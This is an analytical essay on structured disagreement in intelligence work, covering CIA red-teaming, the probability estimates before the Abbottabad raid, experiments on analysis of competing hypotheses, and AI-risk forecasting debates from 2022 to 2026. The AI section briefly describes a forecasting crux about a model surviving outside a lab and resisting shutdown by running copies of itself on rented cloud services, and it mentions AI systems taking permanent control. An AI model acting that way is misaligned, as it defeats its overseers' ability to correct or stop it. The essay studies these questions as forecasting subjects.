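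Some people at the CIA thought a list of techniques was the wrong remedy. A summary from the agency's Sherman Kent Center recommended that analysts continually question one another's assumptions, instead of using special techniques only when they feel the need. Analysts are least likely to feel the need when they are sure, as they were about Iraq.

### What the techniques changed

Twelve years after the law, Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of the RAND Corporation reported in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) that the agencies were using the techniques more and more but had no systematic way to find out whether they helped. In the researchers' small pilot study of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others.

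This result is modest and easy to overstate. An alternative futures exercise produces several outcomes by design. Analysts may also choose such methods for questions that are already open, in which case the breadth came from the question rather than the method. The researchers did not show that the papers were more accurate, and they recommended controlled experiments as well as further reviews. Bruce had promoted these techniques for years, which makes his cautious finding more credible.

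Davis expected most challenges to leave the judgement in place, but thought they could still change how confident analysts are or what evidence they look for next. If so, a count of reversed conclusions would miss most of the benefit. The agencies could instead record analysts' probabilities before and after a challenge, on many questions, and score both sets once the answers are known. They have published no such comparison.

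### The compound in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA followed a courier who had once worked for bin Laden to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The residents burned their rubbish and had no telephone or internet connection, and a tall man sometimes walked in the garden but never left the compound. No one had photographed his face. By the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to attack.

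Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012) and Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012) reconstruct the advice President Obama received on whether Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The CIA's lead analyst put the probability at about 95 per cent, others at about 80, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, at 60. Morell told the President that they were all looking at the same evidence, but that officers who had spent recent years catching terrorists were more confident than those who had lived through the Iraqi weapons estimate. He added that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the one for bin Laden's presence.

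The CIA had its own people test the case that Osama bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists the Red Cell's work before the raid among the successes of red teaming. In late April 2011, Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, asked for one more review by analysts who had not worked on the hunt for bin Laden. He warned the White House that if the raid went wrong, nobody would want a commission to report that they had skipped this step. The reviewers had about two days, and their estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from roughly 40 to 75 per cent.

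Obama told his advisers that it was a coin toss. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who studied the episode in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), thought this wasted information, because nothing he had heard pointed to 50 per cent. A plain average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 is about 69. An average is not ideal either, since the estimates all came from the same evidence and agreement among them would not have been independent confirmation, but their spread was not a reason for choosing 50 per cent.

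Whether the spread mattered depended on what the President stood to gain and lose. If a raid gains G when bin Laden is there and loses L when he is not, it is worth ordering when the probability that he is there is above L ÷ (G + L). The values in the table are invented.

| Gain if he is there | Loss if he is not | Probability needed | Estimates that favour a raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 33% | 40, 60, 80 and 95 |
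| 100 | 100 | 50% | 60, 80 and 95 |
| 100 | 200 | 67% | 80 and 95 |

In the top row, the President would give the same order whichever adviser's number he used, so he could ignore the disagreement. In the bottom row, he would need to know why Morell and the lead analyst differed. Leiter apparently thought the real case was near the top row. He told Obama that even 40 per cent was far better than anything they had had in ten years.

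The President could also have waited. A red team could have helped most with that option, by identifying evidence that would narrow the gap between the 40 and 95 percent estimates. But the CIA had already tried for months to get such evidence, and each week of waiting increased the risk of a leak. The review began two days before the decision, which left no time to collect new intelligence, so it could change only the President's confidence.

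Obama ordered the raid on 29 April, and American special forces found and killed bin Laden on 2 May, Pakistani time. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is 0.0025 for the 95 per cent estimate and 0.36 for the 40 per cent estimate. Morell has maintained that his 60 per cent was a fair reading of the evidence, and one outcome cannot show that he was wrong.

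## Analysis of competing hypotheses: the procedure and the experiments

Morell told Obama that his officers' confidence about bin Laden depended partly on which earlier cases they had lived through. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, had designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to weaken such influences with a written procedure instead of an appointed opponent. He developed it for colleagues working on particularly difficult problems and published it in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. American and British officials later put it in their handbooks. The American handbook, the *Tradecraft Primer*, says that ACH has proved highly effective for large amounts of data. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

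### The eight steps

Heuer thought that analysts usually begin with the answer they suspect, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. But most of that evidence will fit other answers too. From a high temperature a doctor learns that a patient is ill, but not which illness he has. Heuer called evidence diagnostic if it helps to separate one hypothesis from another, and his procedure is mostly a way of finding the diagnostic evidence. These are the steps in his chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*:

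1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with analysts of different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to choose between them.
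5. Compare the hypotheses, trying to disprove them rather than prove them.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Say in advance which future events would show that the analysis was going wrong.

Analysts fill in the matrix row by row, so that they have to compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis before moving on. If they worked down the columns from the start, they would again be collecting evidence for the hypothesis they favour. They also have to enter their own assumptions as rows. In 2002 this might have forced American analysts to write down their assumption that Iraq had forbidden weapons and compare it with the hypothesis that Iraq had none.

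Heuer told analysts to keep a hypothesis until they had evidence against it, even if they had none for it. He was thinking mainly of deception, because a competent deceiver leaves few traces. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the American agencies had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer thought that with ACH they would have considered the possibility that India was hiding its preparations, and would have had to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence if so.

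### Would Iraq retaliate?

Heuer illustrated the method with a question analysts faced in 1993, whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters. He made up the evidence. The table is a simplified version of his matrix. A plus marks evidence that fits a hypothesis, a minus marks evidence that conflicts with it, and a double minus marks a strong conflict.

| Evidence or assumption | No retaliation | Minor attack | Major attack |
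|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein says publicly that he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| Iraq sends its agents more or longer radio broadcasts | − | + | + |
| Iraq wants to avoid another American strike | + | + | − |
| Saddam would lose face if he did nothing | −− | + | + |

Saddam's statement fits every column, because he might promise not to retaliate and then do it anyway. It can't help the analyst choose between the hypotheses, so he deletes the row and keeps a note of it elsewhere. Deleting it doesn't change the count of minuses, since the row had none, but the analyst might otherwise have taken the statement as support for "no retaliation". The broadcasts stay in the matrix, because Iraq would be more likely to send them if it was planning to retaliate.

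The analyst reads down the columns and finds three minuses against no retaliation, one against a major attack and none against a minor one, so he tentatively picks the minor attack. Then he checks what the conclusion depends on. If Saddam didn't care about losing face, "no retaliation" would have one minus and tie with a major attack. If the broadcasts were also routine, "no retaliation" would have no minuses and tie with a minor attack. The case against "no retaliation" therefore consists of one report and the assumption that Saddam cared about losing face. Heuer wrote that analysts often discover in this way how few facts their judgement depends on, however much information they have.

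### Counting minuses and updating probabilities

Heuer told analysts to count the minuses because a hypothesis can fit any amount of evidence and still be false, while one clear conflict may be enough to reject it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this advice misapplies an idea of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. But analysts seldom deal with universal claims. One conflicting report does not refute the hypothesis that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, because the report may be wrong or have another explanation.

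Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief, counts evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how probable it would be if hypothesis A were true and if hypothesis B were true, then multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of the first estimate to the second. Evidence that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, so Heuer was right that analysts can drop it.

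The two methods can still rank the hypotheses differently. In a common version of ACH, analysts rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. The ratings in the next table come from an example by Mandel and colleagues. The probabilities are invented: 90 per cent for a rating of +2, 70 for +1, 50 for 0, 30 for −1 and 10 for −2. The calculation assumes that the odds start even and that the five pieces of evidence are independent.

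| Evidence | Rating for A | Rating for B | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Odds of A to B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | 90% | 70% | 4.2 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 7.5 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 10% | 30% | 2.5 |

A has a score of −2 and B a score of −1, so an analyst who counts inconsistencies will conclude that B is more likely. But by Bayes' theorem, A is two and a half times as likely as B, which gives A a probability of about 71 per cent. The counting rule ignored four pieces of evidence, all of which favoured A.

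The starting odds matter too. If the odds of A had been 1 to 4 before any evidence came in, the final odds would be 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.6, and B would be more likely. The ACH matrix leaves out the starting odds unless the analyst thinks to add them as a row.

Counting minuses also favours hypotheses that no evidence could contradict. The hypothesis that the Soviets had an anti-submarine system too well hidden to detect would have received no minuses. It would therefore have tied with the hypothesis that they had no such system, however unlikely the analyst initially thought a hidden system was.

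Mandel and colleagues also showed that analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose five reports conflict mildly with hypothesis A and three conflict more strongly with hypothesis B. Three analysts all rate each conflict with A as −1, for a total of −5. The first uses −2 freely, rates each conflict with B as −2 for a total of −6, and concludes that A is more likely. The second uses −2 sparingly, rates each conflict with B as −1 for a total of −3, and concludes that B is more likely. The third gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, and finds a tie.

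Heuer called the ranking by minuses rough, and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. He also suggested that analysts could put in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is a number Bayes' theorem uses. The critics' examples therefore count more against the scoring rule that software designers and trainers built on his method than against the matrix.

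### Experiments on confirmation bias

Heuer wanted ACH to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and give it too much weight. In a 1989 experiment, pairs of US Army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would take. The reports they then received supported the two most likely routes equally, but the analysts tended to grow more confident in whichever route they had picked.

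*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. The experiment is better known from the journal article that Paul Lehner and the others published in 2008. Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, studied the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had three possible explanations: a crewman rammed the bags of gunpowder in too hard, friction caused a spark of static electricity, or the gun captain planted a device to kill himself and others.

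The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that ramming and sabotage looked best at first, while friction had the least evidence against it by the end. Half learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read, while the others filled one in only after they had finished.

Participants could tell when new evidence contradicted their current belief, but they gave it less weight than evidence that supported the belief. ACH reduced this bias only among those who had never worked as analysts. Each combination of training and experience had only about six people, so this result is weak evidence either way. The experiment could not measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established why the turret exploded.

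Later experimenters had no more success with ACH. Whitesmith (2019) gave people an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of the evidence, as Karvetski and Mandel report in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020). Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students investigate a suspect. Students who had learned ACH and students who had only read about bias mostly chose questions that could have cleared him, and the two groups ended up about equally sure of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

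Heuer may also have drawn the matrix the wrong way round. In a more recent experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university compared two hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence, with the ratings already filled in. One group saw Heuer's layout, another saw the hypotheses in the rows and the evidence in the columns, and a third read the same information as text. Those with the hypotheses in the rows were the least likely to pick the answer that looks best if one counts only supporting evidence. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read everything about one hypothesis along a line. The participants were mostly women of about 20 with no training in ACH, and nobody has yet repeated the result with analysts, but the layout would be easy to change.

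The same team gave similar tasks to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who were about to start a course. Two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides without being told to. Nearly a fifth counted only supporting evidence, and nine people counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH's scoring rule prescribes. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, almost everyone who had weighed both sides switched to the other answer, but only three of the nine did. This is discouraging for the rule, though nine people is a small sample.

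### Experiments on probability judgements

Mandel and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of accuracy, with 50 British intelligence analysts who had about 14 months' experience on average. Half learned ACH and were told to use it, and the other half worked as they liked and took the training afterwards. All of them judged which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, how common each of 12 characteristics was in it (such as being under 40, having a job or speaking a certain language), and which of these characteristics the man had. Unlike most intelligence questions, this one has correct probabilities, provided the characteristics are treated as independent.

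The table separates the two kinds of information. The middle column, calculated here from the experiment's figures, gives the probabilities someone would reach by ignoring the sizes of the tribes.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the 12 clues alone | Correct probability from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
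| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The clues fit the Acanda slightly better than any other tribe, but so few people are Acanda that the man is probably not one of them. Anyone who considered only how well the evidence fit each hypothesis would have ranked the least likely tribe first.

The probabilities that each analyst gave to the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the control group. The average gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. With 50 analysts, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, an analyst picked at random from the ACH group would do worse than one picked from the control group 62 per cent of the time. Both groups ranked the tribes poorly.

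The poor accuracy of both groups is more striking. Picking numbers at random gave an average error of 33 points, but giving each tribe 25 per cent, without knowing anything, would have given an error of about 14 points. That is smaller than the average analyst's error in either group.

ACH did make analysts much better at rating how useful each clue was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. Yet the ACH users who rated the clues well were no more accurate than those who rated them badly, whereas good raters in the control group were more accurate. Mandel and colleagues did not expect this and want the finding replicated. They suggest that ACH trains people to compare evidence across hypotheses but gives them a poor rule for combining it.

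Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work from the same experiment. They found that four fifths of the control group had arranged the information in a matrix much like Heuer's without being taught to, and that most of the ACH group had not followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The experiment therefore tested ACH training more than it compared the full procedure with unaided thought. The ACH group were also less likely to use the sizes of the tribes, the information that kept the Acanda from coming first.

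Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) tested another misuse of information, counting redundant evidence twice. They gave mock analysts two clues that always occurred together, so the second added nothing to the first. People using ACH tended to count both, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An analyst would make the same mistake by treating two reports from one informant as independent. The participants using ACH judged the probabilities before and after applying it. Their probabilities were less consistent afterwards, and the average of their judgements was less accurate.

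A defender could object that real analysts rarely receive exact percentages that they know to be true, so Karvetski and Mandel wrote six police cases for 227 Canadian graduates, who had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case contained a background check with a conclusion such as "likely" and statements from two informants of varying reliability. The participants had already given a probability for each of these descriptions, so the researchers could compare their answers with those that followed from the participants' own numbers.

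In the researchers' example, a background check gives a 75 per cent chance that the suspect is a street artist, and an informant who is right 55 per cent of the time says the same. A second informant, who is right 95 per cent of the time, says he is a gang member. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he is a gang member is 84 per cent. The sample ACH scores also point to a gang member, so counting inconsistencies can give the right ranking, but it can't show whether the probability is 84 per cent or 55 per cent.

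Across the six cases, ACH gave no advantage on any measure. Both groups changed their minds far too little. By their own numbers, their confidence in the likelier answer should have averaged about 83 per cent, but they expressed about 63. When the researchers repeated a case with the labels swapped, people's probabilities differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a gap that may be due to chance. The ACH users also gave evidence no more reliable than a coin toss about a third of the weight they gave to perfectly reliable evidence.

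### Recalibrating and averaging

Mandel and colleagues (2018) then tried to improve the probabilities the analysts had given. They first adjusted each analyst's four numbers by as little as needed to make them add up to 100 per cent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent would become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15 and nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. Averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61 per cent less than at the start. Averaging the numbers of just three analysts achieved most of the gain.

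Part of this improvement comes from averaging itself, which also reduced the error of random answers. Averages drift towards 25 per cent for each tribe, which is fairly close to the right answer in this case. But an error of 9 points is smaller than the 14 that 25 per cent each would give. Averaging more analysts also steadily improved their ranking of the tribes, while averaging more random answers did not. The analysts' combined answers therefore contained knowledge that was hard to see in any one analyst's answers.

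Agencies also have some evidence from their own work. Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that the forecasts of a group of intelligence analysts were too cautious, and that moving the probabilities further from 50 per cent made them more accurate. An agency can make this adjustment only if it has kept its old forecasts and scored them. Stastny and Lehner (2018) studied a classified prediction market where American analysts made forecasts and could see the combined estimate. Its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the agencies made on the same questions in the usual way.

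Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from one analyst to the next, but not a mistake that they all make. Averaging the agencies' probabilities that Iraq had chemical weapons in 2002 would have given a high and wrong result.

### What the experiments did not measure

Reviewers who later gathered seven articles on six of these experiments concluded that ACH as a whole had little or no benefit for judgement and might harm it. They advised agencies not to make analysts learn or use it. One of the reviewers had taken part in half of the experiments, so their verdict is not wholly independent, but neither Whitesmith nor Maegherman's team had better results. The newer work on layout changes this conclusion little, since it suggests a better matrix but not a better way of adding up its contents. All of these experiments tested people. A language model could fill in the cells much faster, but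 if it counted only the minuses it would still rank A below B in the example above.

Heuer had claimed benefits besides accuracy. The matrix leaves an audit trail of what the analysts considered and how they interpreted it, and two people who disagree can find the cell where their judgements differ. Old matrices would have made it easier for the CIA to trace how its analysis of Iraqi weapons had changed. However, Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that analysts using ACH were less likely than those not using it to reach a final conclusion that matched the judgements they had just made. The sample was small, but an audit trail is not much use if the analyst's conclusion doesn't follow from it.

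The other benefit is in step 1. Heuer cited research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possible explanations, and an analyst who never thinks of the right one can't choose it. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses: four tribes, three causes of an explosion, a gang member or an artist. Mandel and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with such tidy problems, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with harder ones. That is a good argument about the scoring but not about step 1, because a problem that already lists every hypothesis can't show the benefit of looking for more.

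A fair test would use cases in which most people overlook the right answer, and would compare ACH with telling a group to list more possibilities. That group might do just as well, since the Israeli analysts of 1973 needed someone to suggest a limited war more than they needed a matrix for comparing hypotheses.

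## Organised disagreement among AI forecasters, 2022 to 2026

In most of the experiments on ACH, the researchers could work out the right answer. Nobody can work out whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity this century, and people who have studied the question carefully give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Since 2022 several groups have organised arguments among these people. Unlike the intelligence agencies, these groups did not have to appoint anyone to argue the opposing view, because many people already sincerely held it.

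### Paying people to persuade one another

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting studies with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. The other 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team, argued online and wrote out the team's reasons.

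The organisers offered money both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. They could check accuracy on questions due within a few years, but they could not wait until 2100 to check the rest, so they scored participants on distant questions by how well they predicted other people's answers. This gave participants a reason to understand how their opponents thought, which the rules of the 1976 Team B exercise had not done. But it did not reward being right about 2100, and someone who correctly predicted a mistaken consensus would have scored well.

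The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and the gap had hardly narrowed after months of argument.

In 2025 FRI scored the short-term questions that had come due. The experts and the superforecasters had done about equally well across all subjects, but both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On four questions, about three standard tests of AI models and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent. For a gold medal by 2025, the superforecasters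 said 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6. Two companies' models reached the gold standard in July 2025. Under the Brier rule the penalties for those two forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, so the experts did only slightly better on that question.

Newer forecasts show the same order. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18. Todd's choice of which forecasts to revisit could have influenced the result, but he also judged his own predictions too slow.

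Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the near future, where it is usually safe to assume that little will change. That assumption works badly for a fast-moving technology, but this does not mean the AI experts are right about extinction. Someone can correctly predict rapid progress and still be wrong about whether AI systems would want to kill everyone or be able to do so.

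### Eight weeks of looking for a crux

In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with fewer people, who each gave more time, and it published the results in March 2024. This study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what their disagreement rests on. FRI picked eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by other members of the effective altruism movement. That was a narrow circle to recruit from, as PFIAB's was in 1976, but FRI also recruited the other side.

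The participants read background papers, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years. The definition excludes a future in which AI systems take permanent control but billions of people survive, which some people worried about AI think is much more likely than extinction.

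| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that AI risk had begun to get more attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. The two groups understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

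Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. In FRI's example of a fairly good crux, a concerned person starts at 25 per cent and thinks a reassuring event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, his estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it does not, his estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The weighted average must still be 25 per cent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because someone who expects to be more worried later should already be more worried now. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent might have a comparable question that would move him to 3.4 or 0.4 per cent.

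The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models and is now called METR, would find before 2030 that a model could survive on its own outside a laboratory and resist attempts to shut it down. The participants' numbers implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of some 5 per cent. The question also left unclear what counted as resisting shutdown. A model could do so in one sense by running spare copies of itself on several rented cloud services, which is far easier than breaking into guarded computing centres.

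Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody will observe by 2030. The sceptics and the concerned group differed over how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing every last person would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from an analogy with the fate of large mammals when humans arrived, and was more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

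When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median estimate was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the concerned. Many sceptics also thought their own estimates of the risk of extinction were alarmingly high. One thought a 1 per cent risk and a 25 per cent risk called for the same policy. If that is right, the gap between the two groups does not affect which policy to choose. The same may have been true of the differing estimates Obama heard before the Abbottabad raid.

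Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether people on their own side changed their minds by 2030. FRI thought this was most likely because each group would see such a change as a sign of surprising new information. This fits Calvert's result about allies and habitual critics.

### AI 2027 and its opposite

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, in dated steps, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research in 2027 and soon have machines far more capable than any human. That same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It takes a very different view, though nobody had asked either team to oppose the other.

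Kokotajlo's case depends on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems do most AI research, better systems will arrive sooner and then do the research better still. His group expected this loop to start within two to ten years. The scenario needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent it. The companies are lightly regulated and know how to use their own products, and a superintelligent system could help them overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

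Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They argue that a technology's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, and that people are slow to use it where errors can do serious harm. They had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis had done well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in practice.

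They also thought that the world limits how fast AI can learn. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each version had to be safe enough for the road before it could collect the data for the next. New medical or economic knowledge often requires experiments on people, which no society will allow to run as fast as AlphaZero's games.

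The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had focused on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace. It noted that hospitals still had no good sepsis program, but that 76 per cent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed figures of this kind, pointing out that some 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Both sides' figures could be right, since many people can use AI for a small share of their working time.

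The AI Futures writers pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. They concluded that self-driving cars took so long because today's AI needs a great deal of data, a weakness that may not last. But the teenager has already had sixteen years' practice at seeing and moving, so the comparison makes human learning look faster than it is. It also answers only part of the objection, because regulators and patients will still decide how fast a drug trial can go, however little data an AI system needs from it.

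The two teams agreed that the automation of AI research would increase gradually. The AI Futures writers compared this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but still dangerous to ski down. They called the loop in which AI speeds up AI research the key disagreement, and complained that the essay treated it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor did so deliberately, because they thought faster progress in the laboratory would not in itself speed up AI's effects on the world.

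### A statement both sides could sign

At a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a statement from his conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it until everyone accepted it. It appeared later that year in *Asterisk* as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

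The statement lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", which the writers define as AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans, and does so faster and more cheaply. The table gives the main points and what remained in dispute.

| Subject | Agreed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | A normal technology, with gradual adoption | Little |
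| Strong AGI within ten years | Would not be normal | Whether it will come; the AI 2027 team thought it more likely than not |
| Standard tests of AI | AI could match or beat experts on most of them by 2027 or 2028 | How much this would show about real work |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight | Whether this will take five to ten years to fix, or much longer |
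| Safety | Nobody has solved the problem of making AI act as intended | Whether other safeguards would still work on much stronger systems |
| Self-improvement | A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Whether automated research would cause one |

Some of this agreement was easy to reach because it concerned what might happen. Both teams thought it "possible" that AI would beat the standard tests, and nobody on either team would be very surprised if it still failed to book a flight correctly. These judgements are similar to the "could" estimates of 1999.

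They also all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected that early in that year humans would still do most jobs, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", since Kokotajlo's own median date was 2030. A year later the prediction about science looked less safe. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described the best models as already superhuman at mathematics and reported an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. A claimed proof needs checking, and this one came from a mathematician using a model, not from a model working independently. But both sides made the prediction, so if it fails, debate between them would not have exposed the error.

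Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had explained in September why a middle position between the two was hard to find. They also warned readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not have understood it. It was honest of them to turn down this support, but the warning also shows how hard the view is to test. If a weak model is not evidence for the view, a strong one is not much evidence against it, so the test has to come from how people use AI over many years.

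### Changes of mind up to November 2026

The AI Futures group has published its dates repeatedly and moved them in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Later in 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
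| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The first three rows give median dates. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The milestones differ, so the rows do not form a single series, but the direction of each change is clear.

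In April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) attributed the earlier dates mainly to METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete. That length was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the forecasters had assumed. They had also compared *AI 2027* with events, which were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026), they admitted that their main method had huge weaknesses, since nobody knew what length of task an AI would have to complete to count as an automated coder. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates hardly moved.

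On 5 November, METR published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to three times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8, as expected if the causes multiply. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* now forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and put the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

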